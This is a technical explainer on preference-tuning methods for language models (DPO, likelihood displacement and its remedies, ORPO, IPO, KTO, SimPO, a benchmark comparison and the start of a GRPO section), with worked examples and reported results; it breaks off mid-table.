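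The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. A real network can't, because changing its weights to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise A without lowering B. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ, because people usually prefer A to C. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities are about 51%, 19% and 31%. B, the best answer, has lost the most probability, and the average reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.88.

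More data of the same kind would not help, and coverage is already perfect because every answer starts with probability one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ, because it maximises the average reward directly. DPO would also have lowered θ if most comparisons had been between A and B. Its result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected, even when every label is sound. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the best policy, but that the quality of their policies can differ when the policy cannot.

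Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, helped real language models as well as the much simpler one-parameter policy. It gives each training answer an adjustable offset that accounts for what the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% without tuning, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

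Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence depends on a condition on the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours the wrong answer, giving log-probabilities of −26 to the preferred answer and −22 to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives them −25 and −24 has an implicit reward gap of 0.3. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554, yet the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. This is hard to accept, because by their own formula for the RLHF optimum, if the true rewards differ by 0.3, the best RLHF policy also leaves the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. The example is more useful as a warning about both methods, since the KL penalty preserves a bad reference model's ranking unless the difference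 in reward is large compared with β.

They also argue that DPO's updates fade before the order can flip, but this depends on the size of the reference model's error. In the example, the weight has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.40 by the time the two answers are equally likely. If the reference model had favoured the rejected answer by 40 instead of 4, the weight at that point would be 0.02.

### The original experiments

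Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their most controlled test, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores. In the summarisation test, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same policies summarised news articles, which neither had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

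The evidence from dialogue was weaker. The only PPO model in the comparison came from another project, and it did no better than untuned Pythia-2.8B, the base model for the DPO policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. The experiments showed that DPO worked, but not how it would compare with a well-tuned PPO model trained on equal data. According to Lambert, DPO became popular only after developers found suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates for it.

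### A lower loss with a less likely preferred answer

If training brings the policy's log-probabilities for the earlier pair from the reference values of −22 and −26 to −24 and −40, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.4, the gap is 1.2 and the loss is 0.263, well below the 0.437 of the earlier policy. But the preferred answer is now 7.4 times less likely than before training. The loss fell because the rejected answer's probability dropped even more. Other answers have gained the probability that these two lost, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that the loss does not directly constrain which ones.

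Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss goes down, and so does the average log-probability of the preferred answers. It is common. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version of the method, describes suppressing rejected answers, more than raising preferred ones, as the typical way in which DPO widens the margin. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset:

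| Passes through the data | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The drop is in the same direction as in ordinary runs, but its size means little because no developer would make a thousand passes over real data.

Some researchers have argued that DPO inevitably lowers the log-probability of preferred answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises their argument. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, log π − log π_ref equals the negative KL divergence −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers have just fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, those answers resemble a sample from it, so any change in the model's distribution must lower their average log-probability. The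 argument fits what happens in that situation but doesn't cover every dataset. Razin and colleagues found sets of pairs on which DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers.

### Why similar pairs cause trouble

An update meant to make the preferred answer more likely can make it less likely. Razin and colleagues' explanation starts from how a model computes logits. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the hidden embedding, the vector that represents the text so far. To make "No" more likely than "Never", training shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

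For example, suppose that No and Never differ only in how strongly they deny, with No at 2 and Never at 3, and that Yes is at −2 on the same scale. The logits start at 2 for No, 1 for Never and 0 for Yes, so No has a probability of 67% and Yes 9%. Moving one unit in the direction from Never to No, which is towards weaker denial, lowers No's logit by 2 and Never's by 3, and raises Yes's by 2. No is now 7.4 times as likely as Never, up from 2.7 times, which lowers the loss. But No's probability has fallen to 12% and Yes's has risen to 87%. Real training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which favours No, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

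Razin and colleagues observed this outcome in real models. They gave three models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token at the start and at its lowest point, over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Start | Lowest | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
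| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

When the model was trained to prefer Yes over No, which are opposites, the probability moved to harmless variants. When the preferred and rejected tokens had nearly the same meaning, much of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The shift occurred even with a single prompt and a single token, so neither long answers nor conflicts between training examples can be the whole cause.

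Such conflicts may still add to the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also shifts the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs, so lowering the probability of a rejected answer to one question can also lower that of a preferred answer to another.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Add up the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the preferred answer to get H₁, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₂. Then

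CHES = H₁ · H₂ − H₁ · H₁

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and summing. A high score means that the two answers look alike to this particular model. To test it, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest to the highest, and trained a model on each. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred answers lost, and in the lowest groups they gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect, so similarity in wording is a poor guide to which pairs are risky.

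### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same team then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, although both already refused most of them. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in a dataset called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, the team marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose the preferred answer.

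DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out test prompts fell similarly. The preference pairs can explain the drop, because the models already refused most of the time and both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and it shifted probability to answers that complied. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered refusal rates to the same degree. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, since nothing in the training data encouraged more helpfulness.

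This result is awkward because developers commonly have an already tuned model write both answers and then tune it again. The better the model behaves, the more often both answers will be of the same kind.

### When displacement does harm

Many models have improved under DPO even as the preferred answers became less likely. *AIPO* (2024) reports this after repeated rounds of training with a variant of DPO. Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where the answers that gain probability may be as good as the ones that lose it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the drop mostly to outlier tokens. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a steep fall in a few unusual ones can lower the total without changing much of what the model writes.

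Sometimes training should make the preferred answer less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the preferred answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the preferred answers more likely would make this model worse. The situation is realistic, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

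Harm is more likely when the rejected answer was already improbable. A 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the mechanism the squeezing effect. Lowering the logit of one unlikely token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. A token at 90% gets nine times the boost of a token at 10%, so the most likely token gains probability at the expense of nearly everything else, possibly including the preferred answer. The thesis links this to models that start repeating themselves. Sampling answers from the current policy reduces the problem because the policy rarely generates answers to which it assigns very low probability. Running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO also helps, because it makes the rejected ones less unlikely.

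*TD-DPO* (2026) found repetition of this kind in a model for conversations about autism therapy. The training was meant to stop the model from giving in to users who pushed for bad advice. Plain DPO made it more prone to loops because the probability of ending the answer collapsed. It also changed the probabilities of many tokens that appeared in both the preferred and rejected answers and were irrelevant to the preference. A version that focused on the differences between the answers affected the shared tokens less and kept the probability of stopping close to its level after SFT.

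Displacement is unlikely to be harmless in tasks with only one correct action. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) trained a customer-service agent to call the right tools, using 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length. A wide margin sometimes accompanied the loss of previously correct behaviour, and one run's score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The sign of the preferred answers' implicit reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the accuracy on pairs. TRL records this reward during training as "rewards/chosen", and a negative value means that the preferred answers have become less likely than under the reference model.

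### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, which charges the policy directly for making the preferred answer less likely:

loss = DPO loss − (α / number of tokens in the preferred answer) · log π(preferred)

If α = 1 and the preferred answer in the worked example has ten tokens, the policy at −20 and −30 has a loss of 0.437 + 2.0 = 2.437, and the policy at −24 and −40 has a loss of 0.263 + 2.4 = 2.663. The displaced policy now has the higher loss instead of the lower one.

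*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The untuned model solved 55.6% of the test problems. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8%, and DPO with the extra term reached 73.1% on the same pairs. Running SFT on the correct solutions before plain DPO gave only 60.3%, so the term has to be applied during preference training. The log-probability of the correct solutions fell without the term and rose with it. Three more rounds with fresh solutions raised accuracy to 81.6%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same loss to make a model less inclined to flatter and side with its users, and found that it worked better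 than plain DPO for this purpose.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop, but filtering the data increased refusals more. The team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. If the pairs were expensive to label, discarding at least 85% of them wastes a lot of money. The team also ran DPO on human-labelled pairs of answers from a varied set of models, and this caused no displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding similar pairs because they may still carry useful information, and proposes using them in a different kind of update.

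Anchored losses control each answer separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two. APO-zero raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one:

loss = −σ(r̂(preferred)) + σ(r̂(rejected))

APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more strongly, and is meant for a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data. APO-zero does not prevent displacement, and in the worked example it still gives the displaced policy the lower loss, −0.25 against −0.15. At the displaced policy, however, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with the same weight, 0.23, whereas APO-zero gives the preferred answer a weight of 0.25 and the rejected one 0.16. APO-zero also keeps pushing the preferred answer up after the rejected one has become negligible.

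D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared losses on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and an anchored loss gave the best results on each. The best combination of loss and dataset improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that tracks human rankings of models, but they attribute most of the gain to the data. Each pair in that dataset consisted of one of the model's own answers and a version with small corrections by GPT-4-turbo.

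The two teams measured similarity differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the advice to avoid similar pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted shared words and edits, measures that Razin and colleagues had found to be unrelated to displacement. A corrected answer also differs from the original in an important way, which may not be true of two refusals. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead chose pairs with a large difference in quality. Lambert reports that both took their preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

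Pipano and colleagues change the penalty itself. They show that if the objective penalises movement only on the dataset's answers, the KL penalty makes displacement optimal whenever some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Every answer in the dataset then ends up with at most 37% of its original probability. Their replacement, SquaredPO, keeps the form of DPO's loss but divides β by π(y) / π_ref(y) for each answer. When an answer's log-probability falls by 2, its β rises from 0.1 to 0.74 and its implicit reward drops to −1.48 instead of −0.2. So a modest fall in the rejected answer's probability is enough to make the loss small, and a fall in the preferred answer's probability raises the loss much more than under DPO. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

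## ORPO and other methods that train directly on preferences

One remedy for likelihood displacement adds an SFT term to the DPO loss. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) instead adds a small preference term to ordinary SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed it in *ORPO* after noticing a side effect of SFT. When they trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the preferred ones. Good and bad replies in a conversation have a lot in common, so training on one tends to raise the probability of the other.

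### The ORPO loss

loss = −log P(preferred) + λ · [−log σ(log(odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)))], where odds = P / (1 − P)

P is the answer's length-normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.09 and P is 0.45. Without normalisation, the probability of a long answer would be so close to zero that one minus it would be practically 1, and using the odds instead of the probability would add almost nothing.

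Suppose P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The sigmoid of log 1.5 is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6, so the preference term is −log 0.6 = 0.511. The SFT term is −log 0.5 = 0.693. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.744.

The preference term plays a small part in the update. Its weight is 1 / (1 + odds ratio), here 0.4, which ORPO then divides by 1 − P for each answer. That gives 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.67 for the rejected one, or 0.08 and 0.067 after multiplying by λ. The SFT term adds a weight of 1 to the preferred answer. ORPO therefore pushes the preferred answer up about 16 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, while DPO uses equal weights. (Hong and colleagues write that dividing by 1 − P amplifies the update when P is low.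 The formula does the opposite: the factor is 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9.)

Hong and colleagues used a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of probabilities to keep the penalty on rejected answers mild. The preference term falls to 0.105 when the ratio reaches 9. If the preferred answer has P = 0.75, the odds ratio reaches 9 when the rejected answer's P is 0.25, but the probability ratio reaches 9 only when that P is 0.083. When they trained with the probability ratio, the rejected answers' average log-probability soon fell below −4, which is less than 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had overfitted.

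### Training without a reference model

DPO needs a reference model because its implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from that model to the policy. ORPO compares the two answers' probabilities under the policy alone, so it needs no reference model. It also needs no separate SFT stage, because its loss includes an SFT term that teaches the model to answer questions, alongside a preference term that separates good answers from bad ones. Each pair takes two forward passes instead of DPO's four. The memory saving is smaller, because a frozen model needs only about an eighth as much memory as one being trained.

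ORPO's loss has no term that measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The SFT term limits drift by pulling the policy towards the preferred answers, and a small λ, a low learning rate and early stopping limit it further. The preference term also fades as the odds ratio grows. These limits keep the policy near the dataset rather than the original model, and they do little to protect abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise. This matters more for a chat model that has already been carefully tuned than for a pretrained model that needs SFT anyway.

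In tests on Mistral 7B, training with λ = 0.1 raised the probability of the preferred answers without lowering that of the rejected ones. With λ = 0.5, the probability of the preferred answers rose and that of the rejected ones fell. With λ = 1, both fell, as they often do under DPO. The λ = 1 model did better than the λ = 0.1 model on roleplay and the humanities, but worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting facts from text.

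### What the ORPO experiments found

Hong and colleagues first compared ORPO with other methods on OPT models of three sizes, using a reward model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, ORPO's answers beat DPO's 41.7% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, they won 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8% of the time. ORPO won between 69% and 84% of comparisons against SFT alone. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as the policies, so these results show how well each method fitted that data more than how much people would like the answers.

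They then trained larger models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline is an early GPT-3.5 model in version 1 and GPT-4 in version 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B (RLHF) | 71.3% | 5.0% |
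| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The comparison with Zephyr is the fairest, because other developers had tuned that model to do well. ORPO roughly matched it without a separate SFT stage, with differences on version 2 about the size of the standard errors. ORPO's large win over DPO on Phi-2 is less convincing. Llama-2 trained with the same DPO recipe produced answers that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, which suggests that the recipe was at fault.

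ORPO models also gave less varied answers to the same question. Five answers from Phi-2 to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Answers to different prompts were less alike after ORPO (0.52, against 0.60 after DPO), so the model was not repeating a stock reply.

### IPO: a target for the gap

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps DPO's reference model but limits the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, even when labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that with unanimous labels, DPO's best policy never gives the rejected answer, however strong the KL penalty. Labels can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all choose it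 about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this problem because reward models in practice underfit, which keeps their scores finite.

Their analysis shows that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, so the first improvement counts for 0.1 and the second for 0.009. This leads to a squared loss:

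loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected answer. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. In the DPO example where the preferred answer had gained 2 and the rejected one had lost 4, h is 6. DPO would keep increasing h, but IPO would reduce it slightly.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that their IPO objective has a single best policy if the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give. IPO also did better than DPO in their experiments, which used toy problems with a few possible actions rather than language models.

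Limiting the gap doesn't limit how far the probability of each answer can fall. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 8 and that of the rejected one falls by 13, h is exactly 5 and the loss is zero, although the preferred answer is now about 3,000 times less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection in general form. The target is also the same for every pair, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this pushes too hard on pairs of nearly equal quality and too little on pairs with an obvious winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even a perfect fit leaves the ranking wrong if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target.

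### KTO: one answer at a time

Preference pairs are hard to collect outside a labelling project. A user who clicks "thumbs down", for example, has judged one answer and seen no alternative. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (*KTO*, 2024) for these single-answer labels. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

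Let ℓ be the log of the policy's probability for an answer minus the log of the reference model's. The loss is

- for an answer marked good: w_good · [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z))]
- for an answer marked bad: w_bad · [1 − σ(β(z − ℓ))]

The reference point z estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model across prompts. A good answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this general drift. The two weights let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other, and *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to such imbalance.

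With β = 0.1, z = 1 and both weights at 1, a good answer with ℓ = 2 has a loss of 0.475. If ℓ is −60, the loss is almost 1, but the sigmoid is so flat there that the update is about a hundred times weaker than its maximum. KTO therefore barely updates on the examples the model gets most wrong, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on such pairs. KTO's small updates help when the label is a mistake but hurt when the example is merely difficult. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports a consistent finding from the original experiments, that KTO copes well with noisy preference data.

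The main result in *KTO* is that training on good-or-bad labels matched or beat training on pairs. The paper also concludes that no single loss is best for every setting.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

Since DPO can leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one, Meng and colleagues wanted training to use the same quantity that governs generation. Their method, introduced in *SimPO* (2024), takes the average log-probability per token as its reward:

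loss = −log σ(β · [average log-probability of preferred − average log-probability of rejected] − γ)

Suppose the averages are −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 1. Their difference is 0.2, so the sigmoid's input is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. Without the margin γ, the loss would be 0.51. The margin keeps the updates strong until the preferred answer is well ahead. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the margin doesn't cap the gap as IPO's target does.

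*SimPO* reports that its method consistently outperformed existing ones across several training set-ups without exploiting length bias. Dropping the reference model saves up to 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), though *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO can be as memory-efficient if developers run the reference model separately. Without a reference model, nothing anchors the policy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

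| Method | Data | Reference model | What limits drift | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | log-ratios to the reference model; updates fade as the gap grows | no upper limit on the gap; preferred answers can become less likely |
| IPO | pairs | yes | a fixed target for the gap | same target for easy and hard pairs; both answers can still fall |
| KTO | single answers marked good or bad | yes | log-ratios to the reference model; updates fade far from the reference point | can ignore difficult examples |
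| ORPO | pairs | no | SFT term and small λ | nothing holds it near the original model; less varied answers |
| SimPO | pairs | no | only training settings, such as a low learning rate | can drift or collapse; an extra setting, γ, to tune |

### How much the choice of loss matters

Each of these methods beat DPO in at least some of its inventors' tests. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods using the same starting models and data. They searched over settings similarly for each method, trying at least six values of β and usually several learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

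Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested ORPO's central idea of merging SFT and preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SFT alone reached 6.7% and ORPO in its original form 14.8%. Running SFT first and then only ORPO's preference term gave 24.1%, close to the 23.4% for SFT followed by DPO. The original ORPO is more convenient because it needs only one stage, but it scored about nine points lower than this two-stage version. Applying the full ORPO loss after SFT gave just 13.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the SFT term is redundant because the preference term already raises the probability of the preferred answer.

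In the main comparison, every method therefore started from an SFT model, and ORPO used only its preference term, with an added β. The table also includes noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). These three and APO-zero use a separate target for each answer, although Cal-DPO also includes a term for the gap between answers. The comparison did not include KTO.

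| Method | Goal set for | Reddit summaries (3B) | ArenaHard (8B) | Mathematics (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | gap | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | gap | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | gap | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO term | gap | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | each answer | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | each answer | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | each answer | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
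| ASFT | each answer | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

The first two columns of scores are win rates judged by a language model. One of them, ArenaHard, uses difficult user requests. The third column is average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which needs no judge. Going from SFT to any of the eight methods makes a much larger difference than the choice among them. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's term are within 2.5 points of one another on ArenaHard, with margins of error of about 2 points each. SimPO has the highest ArenaHard score of the four and the lowest mathematics score.

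Losses that depend on the gap between the two answers' scores differ more consistently from losses that treat each answer separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four gap-based losses beat all four separate ones, which would happen by chance in one of 70 random groupings. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B and in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, but not in the easy summarisation task. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that separate goals make the model use capacity to move both answers' scores up or down together, which doesn't improve the ranking. In a toy experiment with small networks, the two groups were equally accurate when the data contained no such shared shift. APO-zero's position is surprising given D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' good results with anchored losses. However, they started from an already tuned model, where control over each answer should help most.

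This comparison tuned the settings for each method, which may explain why earlier papers found larger differences. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best β was 0.0003 for Cal-DPO, 0.003 for DPO and 1 for SimPO. DPO's best β rose to 0.1 on mathematics with a different model. Hong and colleagues had run DPO with β = 0.1 throughout and a learning rate at least five times higher than any of DPO's best learning rates in this comparison. A developer who switches methods but keeps the old β is mostly measuring the effect of β rather than the effect of the new method.

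The similar results also have a mathematical explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that as β approaches zero, IPO's updates point in the same direction as DPO's. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) shows more generally that a wide range of losses share the same local update directions and differ only in the weights they give those directions.

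A reference model seems to help most when there has been little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the SFT data from 1% to 100% of about 208,000 conversations. With 10%, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With less than 5%, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than SimPO and ORPO.

A 2026 comparison mostly agrees, with one large exception. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored models in eight categories, from mathematics to roleplay:

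| Model | Before tuning | DPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | – | 7.39 | 7.28 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

On Llama, ORPO's score fell in all eight categories, for example from 8.25 to 2.75 in mathematics and from 6.70 to 1.70 in writing. Because the drop was so broad, training seems to have damaged the model, perhaps through too high a learning rate, rather than taught it the wrong preferences. The lack of a reference model can't fully explain the drop, because SimPO also lacks one and did well on both models. ORPO's SFT term may have contributed, since it trains an already capable model to imitate the dataset's answers even where the model's own are better.

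## Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that serves the same purpose as PPO but doesn't use a value network. The trainer samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards, instead of predicting how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO still needs a source of rewards, which can be a reward model, a judge or a checking program. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version, shows how to combine rewards from several sources in a weighted sum.

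*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, gives two reasons for dropping the value network. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only the finished answer. With networks of 7 billion parameters each, GRPO needs 140 GB, compared with 252 GB for PPO's four networks by the same accounting. Replacing the reward model with a checking program reduces this to 126 GB, and removing the reference model as well leaves 112 GB, all for the policy.

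### One step with four answers

At each step, the policy writes a group of answers to every prompt in a batch. Suppose a group contains four answers to a maths problem, and a program gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other three. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

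The trainer gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, then applies PPO's clipped update. It adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas InstructGPT's trainer subtracted the penalty from each token's reward.

If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing about the problem from such a group, although a KL penalty would still pull it towards the reference model. These groups are common when a problem is much too easy or too hard for the policy. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, every answer will be wrong in 85% of groups of 16.

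Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This doesn't matter when a program marks answers right or wrong, but a reward model's scores nearly always differ a little, and the division can magnify differences that are only noise.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls a failure of credit assignment. If a solution is correct until an error in the last line, the update makes the correct lines less likely too. The effect partly cancels out over many samples, because the same lines also appear in correct solutions. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

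### From a reward model to a checking program

DeepSeek used GRPO with a learned reward in 2024. In 2025 it used GRPO with a verifiable reward to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both R1 models.

| | DeepSeekMath-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
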